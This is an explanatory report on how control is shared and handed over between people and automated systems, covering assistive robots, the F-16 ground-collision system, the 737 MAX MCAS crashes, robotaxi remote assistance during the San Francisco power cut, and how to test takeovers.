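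A robot may be certain that the person wants to reach a door behind a post and still not know which side they want to pass, so its share of control, a, should not depend only on its confidence in the goal. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) trained a robot to give the person more control at such decision points.

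The same error can occur within the machine's own command. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) follows a standard method in which the robot computes an action for each possible goal, then averages the actions, weighted by each goal's probability. If two equally likely goals lie on either side of a post, the average may point at the post even before the person's input is added.

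Switching rules such as Banik and Hovakimyan's avoid the problem by giving only one party control at a time. Another solution is to average the consequences of each action instead of the commands. The robot keeps a probability for each goal, estimates how long the journey to each goal would take after each action, and takes the action with the lowest expected time. The times below are invented and include a heavy penalty for hitting the post.

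| Action now | Person wants to pass left | Person wants to pass right | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 5 s | 9 s | 7 s |
| Steer right | 9 s | 5 s | 7 s |
| Go straight | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Slow down | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s |

When both sides are equally likely, the robot should slow down to give the person time to show their choice. It should steer left once the probability of "left" exceeds 75%.

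This method can also help before the goal is clear. If two cups stand side by side across a table, the robot can help move the hand forward because that brings it closer to both. A robot that waits until it is confident about one cup would offer no help during that part of the movement. The calculation depends on a list of possible goals, so it can produce the wrong help if the person wants something that isn't on the list.

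### Recent results with robots

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the incomplete list by having a language model propose new goals as the scene changes. After someone opens an oven, for example, the model might add "put food in the oven". The robot helps only when it gives one goal a probability above 0.8, and even then a is just 0.1. The person gets full control back if their movements match none of the goals.

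Twelve people did household tasks with this system, an unassisted joystick and two rival systems, and 11 preferred this system. With it, they spent less time working the joystick than they did unassisted, but succeeded about as often and took about as long. Users complained that one rival, *SAPS* (2026), often resisted their inputs, and that the other kept interrupting with wrong guesses. The participants were mostly young adults recruited on a campus, and people who find a joystick difficult might benefit more or prefer stronger help.

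Larger gains are possible in some tasks. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a system that infers the goal from the operator's gaze and the arm's motion, and adjusts the robot's share of control according to its uncertainty across all the possible goals. The system cut object retrieval time by at least 61% and human input by at least 60% compared with two other shared-control systems.

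A person and a machine can also share control by working at different levels of detail. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for delivery robots on pavements. When the robot needs help, the operator draws a rough path on the video, gives an arrow for speed and direction, or types an instruction such as "slow down". The robot turns this into wheel movements and continues to avoid obstacles. Because the operator doesn't control the wheels directly, the system doesn't have to average the operator's steering commands with the robot's. The operator can still take full manual control with a joystick.

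Ma and colleagues compared AURA with two navigation models, NoMaD and CityWalker, and with Google's general-purpose model Gemini. They used 16 real routes totaling about 2.8 km.

| System | Time under human control | Emergency interventions per 100 m | Distance off track |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 1.73% | 17 | 10.5% |
| NoMaD | 9.74% | 43 | 11.3% |
| CityWalker | 14.56% | 48 | 20.0% |
| Gemini | 16.9% | 256 | 32.0% |

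In an hour of driving, 1.73% is about one minute and 9.74% is nearly six. AURA still needed an emergency intervention about every 6 metres, so someone had to watch it closely. The percentages count only the time under human control, so they greatly understate how much of the operator's attention the robot needs. AURA also strayed off track nearly as much as NoMaD.

Ma and colleagues also report that high-level instructions reduced the frequency of takeovers by 44%. That figure comes from replayed video. Software judged when a person would have needed to intervene, and the researchers assumed each takeover lasted two seconds. The road tests are better evidence of how much human control the robot needs.

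### Correcting only what is unsafe

Many people want to steer for themselves and need the machine only to prevent an accident. In that case, the software can choose the command that is closest to the person's and still meets a safety condition.

Suppose a powered wheelchair must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. Its designers might limit its speed towards the wall, in metres per second, to

0.5 × (distance to the wall in metres − 0.5)

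At 1.5 metres from the wall, the software limits speed towards it to 0.5 metres per second. If the person asks for 0.8 towards the wall and 0.3 along it, the software reduces the first speed to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. At 0.7 metres, the limit falls to 0.1. In the middle of the room, the limit is high enough that the person has complete control.

At the post, this method would increase a 10-degree left turn to the necessary 15, and would never pull a person who is steering left back towards the right. Some surgical robots use a version that the operator can feel, in which the controls push back as an instrument approaches a forbidden area.

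The method does not help the person reach their goal, and it works only as well as its safety condition. A wheelchair that must stay half a metre from every surface cannot pull up to a table. If a sensor detects a wall that isn't there, the software blocks a harmless movement.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system takes control from the pilot only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery at that moment, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

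A fighter diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 180 metres during a one-second roll and roughly another 470 metres in the pull-up. Recovery must therefore start at least 650 metres above flat ground, plus a safety margin. If the system acted five seconds earlier, it would take over at more than 1,500 metres. Fighter pilots often dive at that height on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

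The designers therefore ranked their aims as "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collisions". It makes sense to put preventing crashes last, because a system that causes accidents or disrupts normal flying would not stay in use long enough to prevent many. Because the system acts so late, it has little margin for errors in the map or the aircraft's position.

In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a tight turn over Arizona. His F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet and reached more than 650 knots before the system pulled it up. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

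### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make the airliner handle acceptably when its nose was unusually high. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS could move the tail by 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches under their thumbs, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

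Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation as a familiar fault, in which the tail's motor runs when it shouldn't, and respond within about four seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the other effects of a failed sensor. For the Lion Air crew, those effects included a vibrating control column that warned of a stall, and conflicting speed and altitude readings. According to a 2020 US House committee report, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator.

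The pilots could override MCAS if they identified the problem. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before, and they landed safely after using two switches to cut power to the tail's motor.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines to use those switches. An Ethiopian Airlines crew did so on 10 March 2019, but the switches also disabled the electric control they needed to move the tail back. With the engines still at high power, the aircraft was soon flying too fast for the crew to turn the backup wheel by hand. The electric control came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

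| | Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 | MCAS as first delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Aircraft's position and path, a terrain map, and checks on the data | One sensor, not compared with the other |
| Authority | A brief pull-up, then the pilot has control again | Repeated movements that could add up |
| Visibility | Pilots know about it, and symbols on their display warn that it is about to act | Not in the manual, and no indication that it was active |
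| Ease of override | A switch on the stick cancels the manoeuvre | Thumb switches only paused it; stopping it also disabled electric control of the tail |

A false activation of MCAS can also do more harm than one of the fighter's system. An unnecessary pull-up usually takes a fighter away from the ground, while an unnecessary nose-down push soon after take-off sends an airliner towards it. MCAS therefore needed stronger evidence than the fighter's system before activating, but the evidence it had was weaker.

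Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the US authorities allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It moves the tail only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always counter the movement by pulling back on the control column. Pilots must also practise responding to a false activation in a simulator.

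## Stopping safely and calling remote staff

The F-16's automatic pull-up gives a pilot who has passed out time to recover, but a car whose driver has passed out has to find somewhere to stop. Under UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 car can begin its minimum-risk manoeuvre 10 seconds after a takeover request if the driver has not responded. Its designers still have to decide where the car should stop and who will help afterwards.

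### Choosing where to stop

| Action | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The system works and lacks only an answer from a person | The problem gets worse on the way |
| Slow down | The sensors cannot see as far as usual | Faster traffic behind |
| Stop in the lane | Steering is failing, or someone may be under the car | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |
| Reach the hard shoulder | The car can still steer and see the next lane | A crash while changing lane |
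| Land, for an aircraft | A runway or clear ground is within reach | People or obstacles on the ground |

Garmin's Autoland, available on some small aircraft, chooses a runway, informs air traffic control and lands if the pilot stops responding.

For a car, designers can compare stopping places by adding two risks:

total risk = risk of getting there + risk per minute once stopped × minutes until someone moves the car

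The figures below are invented.

| Stopping place | Risk of getting there | Risk per minute once stopped | Total if help takes 20 minutes | Total if help takes 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 1 | 2 | 41 | 5 |
| Hard shoulder | 6 | 0.2 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Next exit | 15 | 0.05 | 16 | 15.1 |

With a 20-minute wait, the hard shoulder is clearly best. If help comes within two minutes, stopping in the lane is slightly better, so the choice depends partly on how fast the company's staff respond. It also depends on the car's condition. If a broken side sensor raised the risk of reaching the shoulder or the exit to 50, the car should stay in its lane even with a 20-minute wait.

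Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told a US senator that its lorries would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if a request for help went unanswered. Waymo wrote in a letter to the same senator that its robotaxis pull over after a collision whether or not remote staff confirm that one occurred.

Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), because its software had not recognised that she was underneath. A car that pulls over after every collision therefore needs a reliable way to detect a trapped person before it moves. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle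 Regulations* (2026) recounts that Cruise lost its permit after regulators accused it of misrepresenting the crash.

### Two Teslas stopped in live lanes

In October 2025, two people died in Teslas that had stopped on American motorways. At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October, a lorry driver on Interstate 4 in Florida tried to avoid a Model 3 standing in the centre lane but hit it and pushed it into another lorry (WKMG, *Fatal crash shuts down I-4 in Seminole County*, 2025). Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a Ford pickup hit another Model 3 from behind in Mesa, Arizona (Popa, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, 2026).

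Florida police could not explain why the car had stopped. In August 2026, Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the crash by place, time and car model to a report Tesla had filed with the regulator NHTSA. In that report, Tesla confirmed that its driver assistance was engaged and that the car's speed was 0 mph. It withheld its description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was designed for that road, calling them confidential business information. Tesla withheld the same details about the Arizona crash.

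Even the term "engaged" is imprecise. Carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*. The published fields do not show whether the system or the driver stopped the car.

Electrek suspects "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, but says the driver may have had a medical emergency. If the car braked for nothing, the system created the danger, and Tesla would need to improve its obstacle detection. If the driver had stopped responding, the car may have stopped as designed, and the fault would be where it stopped. Tesla has data that could show which explanation is right.

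The crashes show that stopping in a live lane can be deadly for the people inside the car. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many of its cars have stopped this way without being hit, so outsiders can't calculate how often such stops lead to a crash.

### UN Regulation 185

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum adopted Regulation 185, which covers systems that do all of the driving. Such a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring vehicles in use and on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. Manufacturers therefore have to justify much of their fallback design themselves.

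Some of these vehicles have a fallback user, such as the driver of a Level 3 car. According to the regulation's working papers, as summarised by the tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, the car must continuously give this person enough information to take over, for example through dashboard colours or lighting. It can assess their readiness partly by whether they have looked at the windscreen, windows, mirrors or instruments. Draft guidance adds that manufacturers should test takeovers with people who resemble the expected users, not only with engineers.

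A vehicle without a fallback user has to deal with its own failures. A car with a fallback user can pass control to that person when, for example, a police officer orders it to move. For other vehicles, the draft guidance allows the manufacturer to use remote staff or let the officer drive.

In the regulation, a "mitigated risk condition" is the state a vehicle should reach after a failure. In May 2026, its drafters proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this term in a table of requirements. The new wording is more accurate because a car that stops in a live lane has reduced some risks without reaching the lowest possible risk. The regulation also forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, which gives manufacturers a reason to avoid such stops.

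But its reporting rules may miss some of them. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April, pointed out that a manufacturer must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place. The text does not define an unsafe place. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records later changes to the fallback requirements, but its summary does not mention this gap.

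The drafters also found that vehicles with and without a fallback user might need to reach a mitigated risk condition differently. They had not fully explored the differences, so they recommended that the guidance not explain them yet. They listed remote assistance as a topic for later work. On 15 October, regulators and manufacturers held their first workshop on applying the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

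### Monitoring, assisting and driving from a distance

A vehicle with nobody inside to help can contact remote staff. Companies use these staff in three ways, which differ in who controls the vehicle and what happens when the person responds slowly.

| | What the person does | Who steers and brakes | If the person responds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Watches for trouble and calls for help or orders a stop | The vehicle | Trouble lasts longer |
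| Remote assistance | Answers a question, approves a plan or proposes a path | The vehicle | The vehicle waits or decides alone |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates over a video link | The person | The vehicle follows outdated commands |

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has a shared pool of remote assistance staff. When a car sends a question, any available person with the right training answers it and then returns to the pool. Staff do not watch particular cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors its fleet, but its staff give guidance only when a car requests it.

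Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 16 km/h. Tesla argues that this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive.

Remote assistance is not always clearly distinct from remote driving, because moving a car a short distance several times is close to driving it very slowly. Tesla's staff can "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at about 3 km/h with the steering at fixed angles, but as of February 2026 it had not used the tool outside training.

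### What the companies have disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. The table combines their letters with later answers published in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way, in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | Staff and location | One-way delay | Remote driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
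| Waymo | About 70 on duty; Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | No |
| Tesla | Number not given; Texas, California | Not given | Up to 16 km/h |
| Zoox | Number not given; US | 333 ms at worst | No |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small number"; Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Number not given; Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | No |
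| Nuro | Number not given; US | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora | Number not given; Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out how heavily the vehicles depend on people or whether a company has enough staff.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each person on duty. The number each person handles at once differs because some cars are parked and some staff deal with collisions and emergency services. Waymo kept its actual ratio confidential. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the staff as "overseeing" the fleet, which suggests more continuous attention than Waymo says they give.

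About half of Waymo's remote staff on duty are in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. Markey's office objects that these staff may not know American road rules and that the longer connection delay adds risk. Waymo says it trains them in those rules. The extra 100 milliseconds of delay matters little when staff take several seconds to answer a question, but it would matter much more if they were driving the car.

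Every company told Markey that its vehicles would reject dangerous advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a proposed path because a cyclist was approaching. But the NTSB found that another Waymo illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. A car can check a proposed path against its sensor data, but it is less able to check the answer to a question it asked because it could not interpret the scene. Its authority to reject advice therefore gives little protection against wrong answers to such questions.

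### Delay and a narrow view

Remote driving involves two delays, one while the picture reaches the operator and one while the command travels back. If each delay is 250 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres between an event and the response, even if the operator reacts instantly. If the operator takes a second to react, the car travels 21 metres, or about 7 metres at Tesla's limit of 16 km/h.

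Delay also makes steering harder. An operator who sees the car drifting may turn the wheel, see no immediate change and turn it further. By the time the video shows the first turn, the car has turned too far. People who control machines with a delay often learn to make a small movement and wait for the result, which works for parking but not in moving traffic.

Markey's office cites a 2019 paper suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance. Any such limit would depend on what the operator has to decide. An operator can take 10 seconds to identify a road closure in front of a stopped car, but a path around a cyclist may be out of date after one second.

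A remote operator also has less information than a driver would. Video does not convey how the road feels or how hard the car is braking, and an object may be outside the camera's view. The operator has not seen how the situation developed before joining. Adding cameras widens the view, but the operator then takes longer to look it over.

The choice of cameras affects whether a remote operator can correct the car. Motional's staff see the vehicle's surroundings only through its external sensors and cameras. They may interpret a picture better than the software, but they cannot report a hazard that no sensor has captured. If a vehicle cannot continue even with their advice, Motional may send someone to it.

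### How many vehicles one person can support

Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out and estimate it as

fan-out = time a machine can be left alone ÷ time it needs attention + 1

If a robotaxi needs 1.5 minutes of help once an hour, it can be left alone for the other 58.5 minutes. The fan-out, or the number of vehicles one person can support, is 58.5 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 40. The added 1 is the vehicle the person is helping while the others work alone. A fleet of 100 vehicles would therefore need 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 people.

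Adding up the work gives the same answer. One hundred requests an hour, at 1.5 minutes each, make 150 minutes of work, which keeps 2.5 people busy on average. Three people could handle the requests if they arrived at even intervals. If they arrive at random, some will coincide and vehicles will have to queue. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests are independent and that most take less than the average time while a few take much longer.

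| Staff on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Requests waiting over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 70% | 2.1 minutes | 36% |
| 4 | 63% | 32% | 19 seconds | 4% |
| 5 | 50% | 13% | 5 seconds | 0.5% |

Staff who are idle half the time may look wasteful to a manager, but that spare time is what keeps the queue short.

The estimate also assumes that people can switch between vehicles instantly. If they need another 30 seconds to understand each new scene, the work rises to 200 minutes an hour. Three people can do only 180, so the queue keeps growing. The estimate doesn't account for fatigue either, although Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility gives its staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, so it needs extra people to cover the breaks.

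The assumption that requests are independent is the one most likely to fail in an emergency. If 50 of the 100 vehicles sent requests at once, four people spending 1.5 minutes on each would take 18 minutes to reach the last vehicle.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

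The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's version.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to detect dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
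| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis |

829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a figure some news reports mistook for the number of stalled cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

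The backlog does not explain every blockage. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with dark junctions in the first hours, but the firefighters at the substation had to move a car well before the surge. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city documented at least four and believes its records are incomplete.

People had trouble reaching Waymo too. Emergency dispatchers called its hotline 31 times between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge that delayed help for its cars. The city therefore could not rely on the hotline when the cars' requests went unanswered.

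Waymo told Markey two months later that its cars resolve most questions themselves before a person replies. But at some dark junctions, the cars waited for a reply. A human was in the loop for that decision, regardless of what the company calls the arrangement, and the cars had no suitable default when the human was busy.

The number of staff needed would have depended heavily on how long each answer took. Waymo has not published that time or how often its cars ask for help. If all 829 cars had been on the road at once and each had asked for help every 10 minutes, answers lasting 1.5 minutes would have kept 124 people busy, well above the roughly 70 people Waymo had on duty worldwide in February. Answers lasting 15 seconds would have required about 21 people.

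Stopped cars can also create more work by blocking others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each request separately cannot plan that order.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. The cars' caution might have caused little trouble in a small fleet. It became a problem because Waymo had not ensured that its staff could answer as many requests as its cars could make.

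### Spare staff, priorities and fewer requests

Companies can add staff, answer the most urgent requests first or reduce the number of requests. The table applies these remedies to the earlier example of 50 simultaneous requests, assuming that no more than four of the vehicles are blocking emergency services.

| Arrangement | Longest wait for a vehicle blocking an ambulance | Longest wait for any vehicle |
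|---|---|---|
| Four staff, first come, first served | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Ten staff, first come, first served | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Four staff, urgent requests first | None | 18 minutes |
| Four staff, and one instruction to the fleet that makes 45 requests unnecessary | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

Spare staff are the best protection against ordinary random peaks, but a company that relied on them for rare emergencies would have to pay many people to sit idle in between. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave the city no numbers. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and can call in more people, transfer work between centres or take robotaxis out of service. Taking vehicles out of service is useful when no more trained staff are available, provided the vehicles can park without help.

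Priority rules take few resources and protect the people most at risk, but they work only if someone or something can identify which vehicles are in the way. A car may not detect that an ambulance two streets away needs to pass. Emergency crews do know, so they need a line with separate staff from those who handle calls from the cars. California's new rules require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let local officials electronically order vehicles out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

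Reducing requests helps most when many vehicles are sending the same one. Waymo can now mark an area as having no power so that its cars there need not request confirmation at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). It has also added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. One person's decision can then replace hundreds of answers, but a mistake would affect every car in the area. Marking an area this way also removes a human check at junctions where other drivers may behave unpredictably. Waymo would need to compare crossings made with and without confirmation to know how much safety the check provided.

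Designers can also change what a vehicle does while it waits. A robotaxi could send its question before it reaches the junction and, if nobody answers in time, turn off onto another road or park at the kerb. This would resemble the transfer-of-control strategies that Scerri and colleagues gave their meeting agents, which decide in advance what to do if the person does not reply.

California's new reporting rules could miss many of the delays that such a change would prevent. Companies must report when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it, including how long it stood there and whether it blocked emergency services. The rules do not cover a car that waits 10 minutes for an answer and then drives on. The utilities regulator separately counts stops of two minutes or more, including these waits, but companies usually treat those figures as confidential.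 San Francisco has asked the regulator to publish them so that the city can plan for the next emergency.

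## Testing whether a handover works

Ordinary use did not show Waymo that a power cut would overwhelm its remote staff. Designers should look for such conditions before they release a system, and a test plan has five steps:

1. State a claim that the results could disprove.
2. Choose operators who resemble the people who will use the system.
3. Choose the failures they will face, including some they do not expect.
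4. Measure what the person and the machine do, together and separately.
5. Keep measuring once the system is in use.

### Stating the claim

A claim about handover should specify the drivers, the situation and the failure rate, because "drivers can take over safely" is too vague to test. For example, a designer could claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 takeover requests end in a collision when the request is for road works, the car is travelling at up to 130 km/h, and the driver has owned it for at least a month.

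This claim covers the whole arrangement, so a request that the driver misses still counts as a success if the car stops safely. Designers need a separate limit on missed requests, because a car that stopped on the motorway after every tenth request would create new dangers. They should set both limits before the test, so that they cannot choose them to fit the results.

### Choosing the operators and the failures

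Soares, Lobo and colleagues noted in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (2021), a review of 36 simulator studies, that many takeover experiments recruit whoever is easiest to find. Manufacturers often use professional test drivers. Liang and colleagues calculated that takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds in the manufacturers' tests described earlier. That average is a poor guide to how a tired owner would respond.

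A handover test should include failures caused by known limits, such as faded lane markings, and by unforeseen malfunctions. Designers can approximate an unforeseen malfunction by disabling a sensor or feeding it false data without telling the operator. Some faults should develop slowly, and some should produce no takeover request. In a review of failure-detection research, MITRE, a US research organisation, describes early experiments in which people quickly noticed faults that caused large errors. A test made up only of such faults would therefore make operators seem more vigilant than they are.

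Tests should also vary the hazards. Azimi and colleagues found that drivers respond differently to pedestrians and crashed vehicles, so designers who test only one learn little about the other.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | How soon the driver acts | Whether the action was right |
| Smallest time to collision | How close the driver came to hitting something | Dangers that appear only if another vehicle changes speed |
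| Lane deviation | How steadily the driver steers | Steady driving in the wrong place |
| Missed requests | How often nobody responds | Drivers who respond and then crash |
| Awareness questions | What the driver knows about the surroundings | Whether the driver can use that knowledge in time |
| Person and machine together, compared with each alone | Whether the arrangement beats the alternatives | Why it does or does not |

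Researchers who measure takeover time up to the driver's first steering or braking movement still disagree about how large that movement must be. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers and listed ten end points. In one study, the driver had to turn the wheel by 0.25 degrees, and in another by 10 degrees. Drivers could therefore seem to take over faster with one design only because its researchers chose a smaller movement.

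The measurement also stops too early to show whether the driver has regained full control. Schwarz cites research suggesting that drivers may take about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely.

Time to collision assumes that both vehicles keep their current speeds. If two cars are 5 metres apart and both travelling at 130 km/h, the gap is not closing, so the calculation shows no danger. But if the car in front brakes, the one behind will probably hit it.

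Researchers commonly report lane deviation as the standard deviation of the car's position in the lane, which measures how much the car wanders. A driver who stays exactly 0.8 metres to one side of the centre scores zero, the best possible result, and a driver who swerves to avoid an obstacle scores badly.

An average response time can hide missed requests. If 18 of 20 drivers respond in 2.5 seconds on average and two never respond, the average is still 2.5 seconds because it leaves out the two who didn't respond. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers among takeover times, so an average can hide them too. Soares and colleagues reviewed 36 studies, all of which reported takeover times, but only nine reported time to collision and only eight reported the crash rate.

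To test a driver's awareness, researchers can freeze a simulator, blank the screens and ask the driver what is in the next lane. The pause interrupts the takeover, so they need separate, uninterrupted runs to see how drivers complete it. After the first pause, drivers may also start memorising the traffic in case they are asked again.

Comparing the handover with the car alone and the driver alone can show whether a takeover request is worth making. Suppose a car avoids a collision in 990 of 1,000 simulated encounters with road works when it stops by itself, but in only 970 when it signals the driver to take over. The request then does harm, provided the simulation includes the traffic that might hit the stopped car. A group driving manually would show whether the automation improves on ordinary driving.

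### The first failure

People respond worst the first time an automatic system fails, because they do not expect it. Lecture slides from NASA call this the "first failure". The owner of a reliable car may experience one serious failure in several years, so a designer needs to know how the owner will handle it.

Training does not necessarily remove the surprise. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), from the publisher of *Human Factors*, describes a simulator study of 18 Boeing 747 pilots by the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar circumstances. A test that repeated the training exercise would not have revealed these difficulties.

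Averaging over repeated trials can hide how often drivers crash the first time the automation fails. Suppose 20 drivers each take over nine times when the automation fails, and six crash the first time but nobody crashes afterwards. The crash rate is 6 out of 180, or 3.3%, across all the trials, but 6 out of 20, or 30%, for the first failure.

Many experiments give drivers practice at taking over. Soares and colleagues found that most studies began with a practice drive, which usually included switching between manual and automated driving, so the first takeover measured was usually not the driver's first. Requests can also be predictable. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), every request came 30 to 60 seconds after a session began. Some participants in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) could roughly predict when a request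 would come, which may have made them faster than drivers on a road.

People who have never used a simulator may respond slowly only because the controls are unfamiliar, so researchers can let them practise steering and braking without showing them a failure. Repeated trials are an efficient way to compare warning signals, since each driver can try all of them. But a signal that works well once people have learned it may confuse them the first time. Designers should therefore also run a test in which each participant faces one unannounced failure after a long uneventful period, with different people for each design, and report those results separately.

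### Simulator, test track and road

A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same results as tests on the road, and relative validity if it shows the same differences between designs or conditions. Relative validity is enough for choosing the better of two warning signals, but setting a time budget in seconds requires absolute validity.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla on English motorways. Both groups received frequent requests to switch between manual and automated driving, with no hazard ahead.

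| Median time | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control from the car | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Giving control to the car | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

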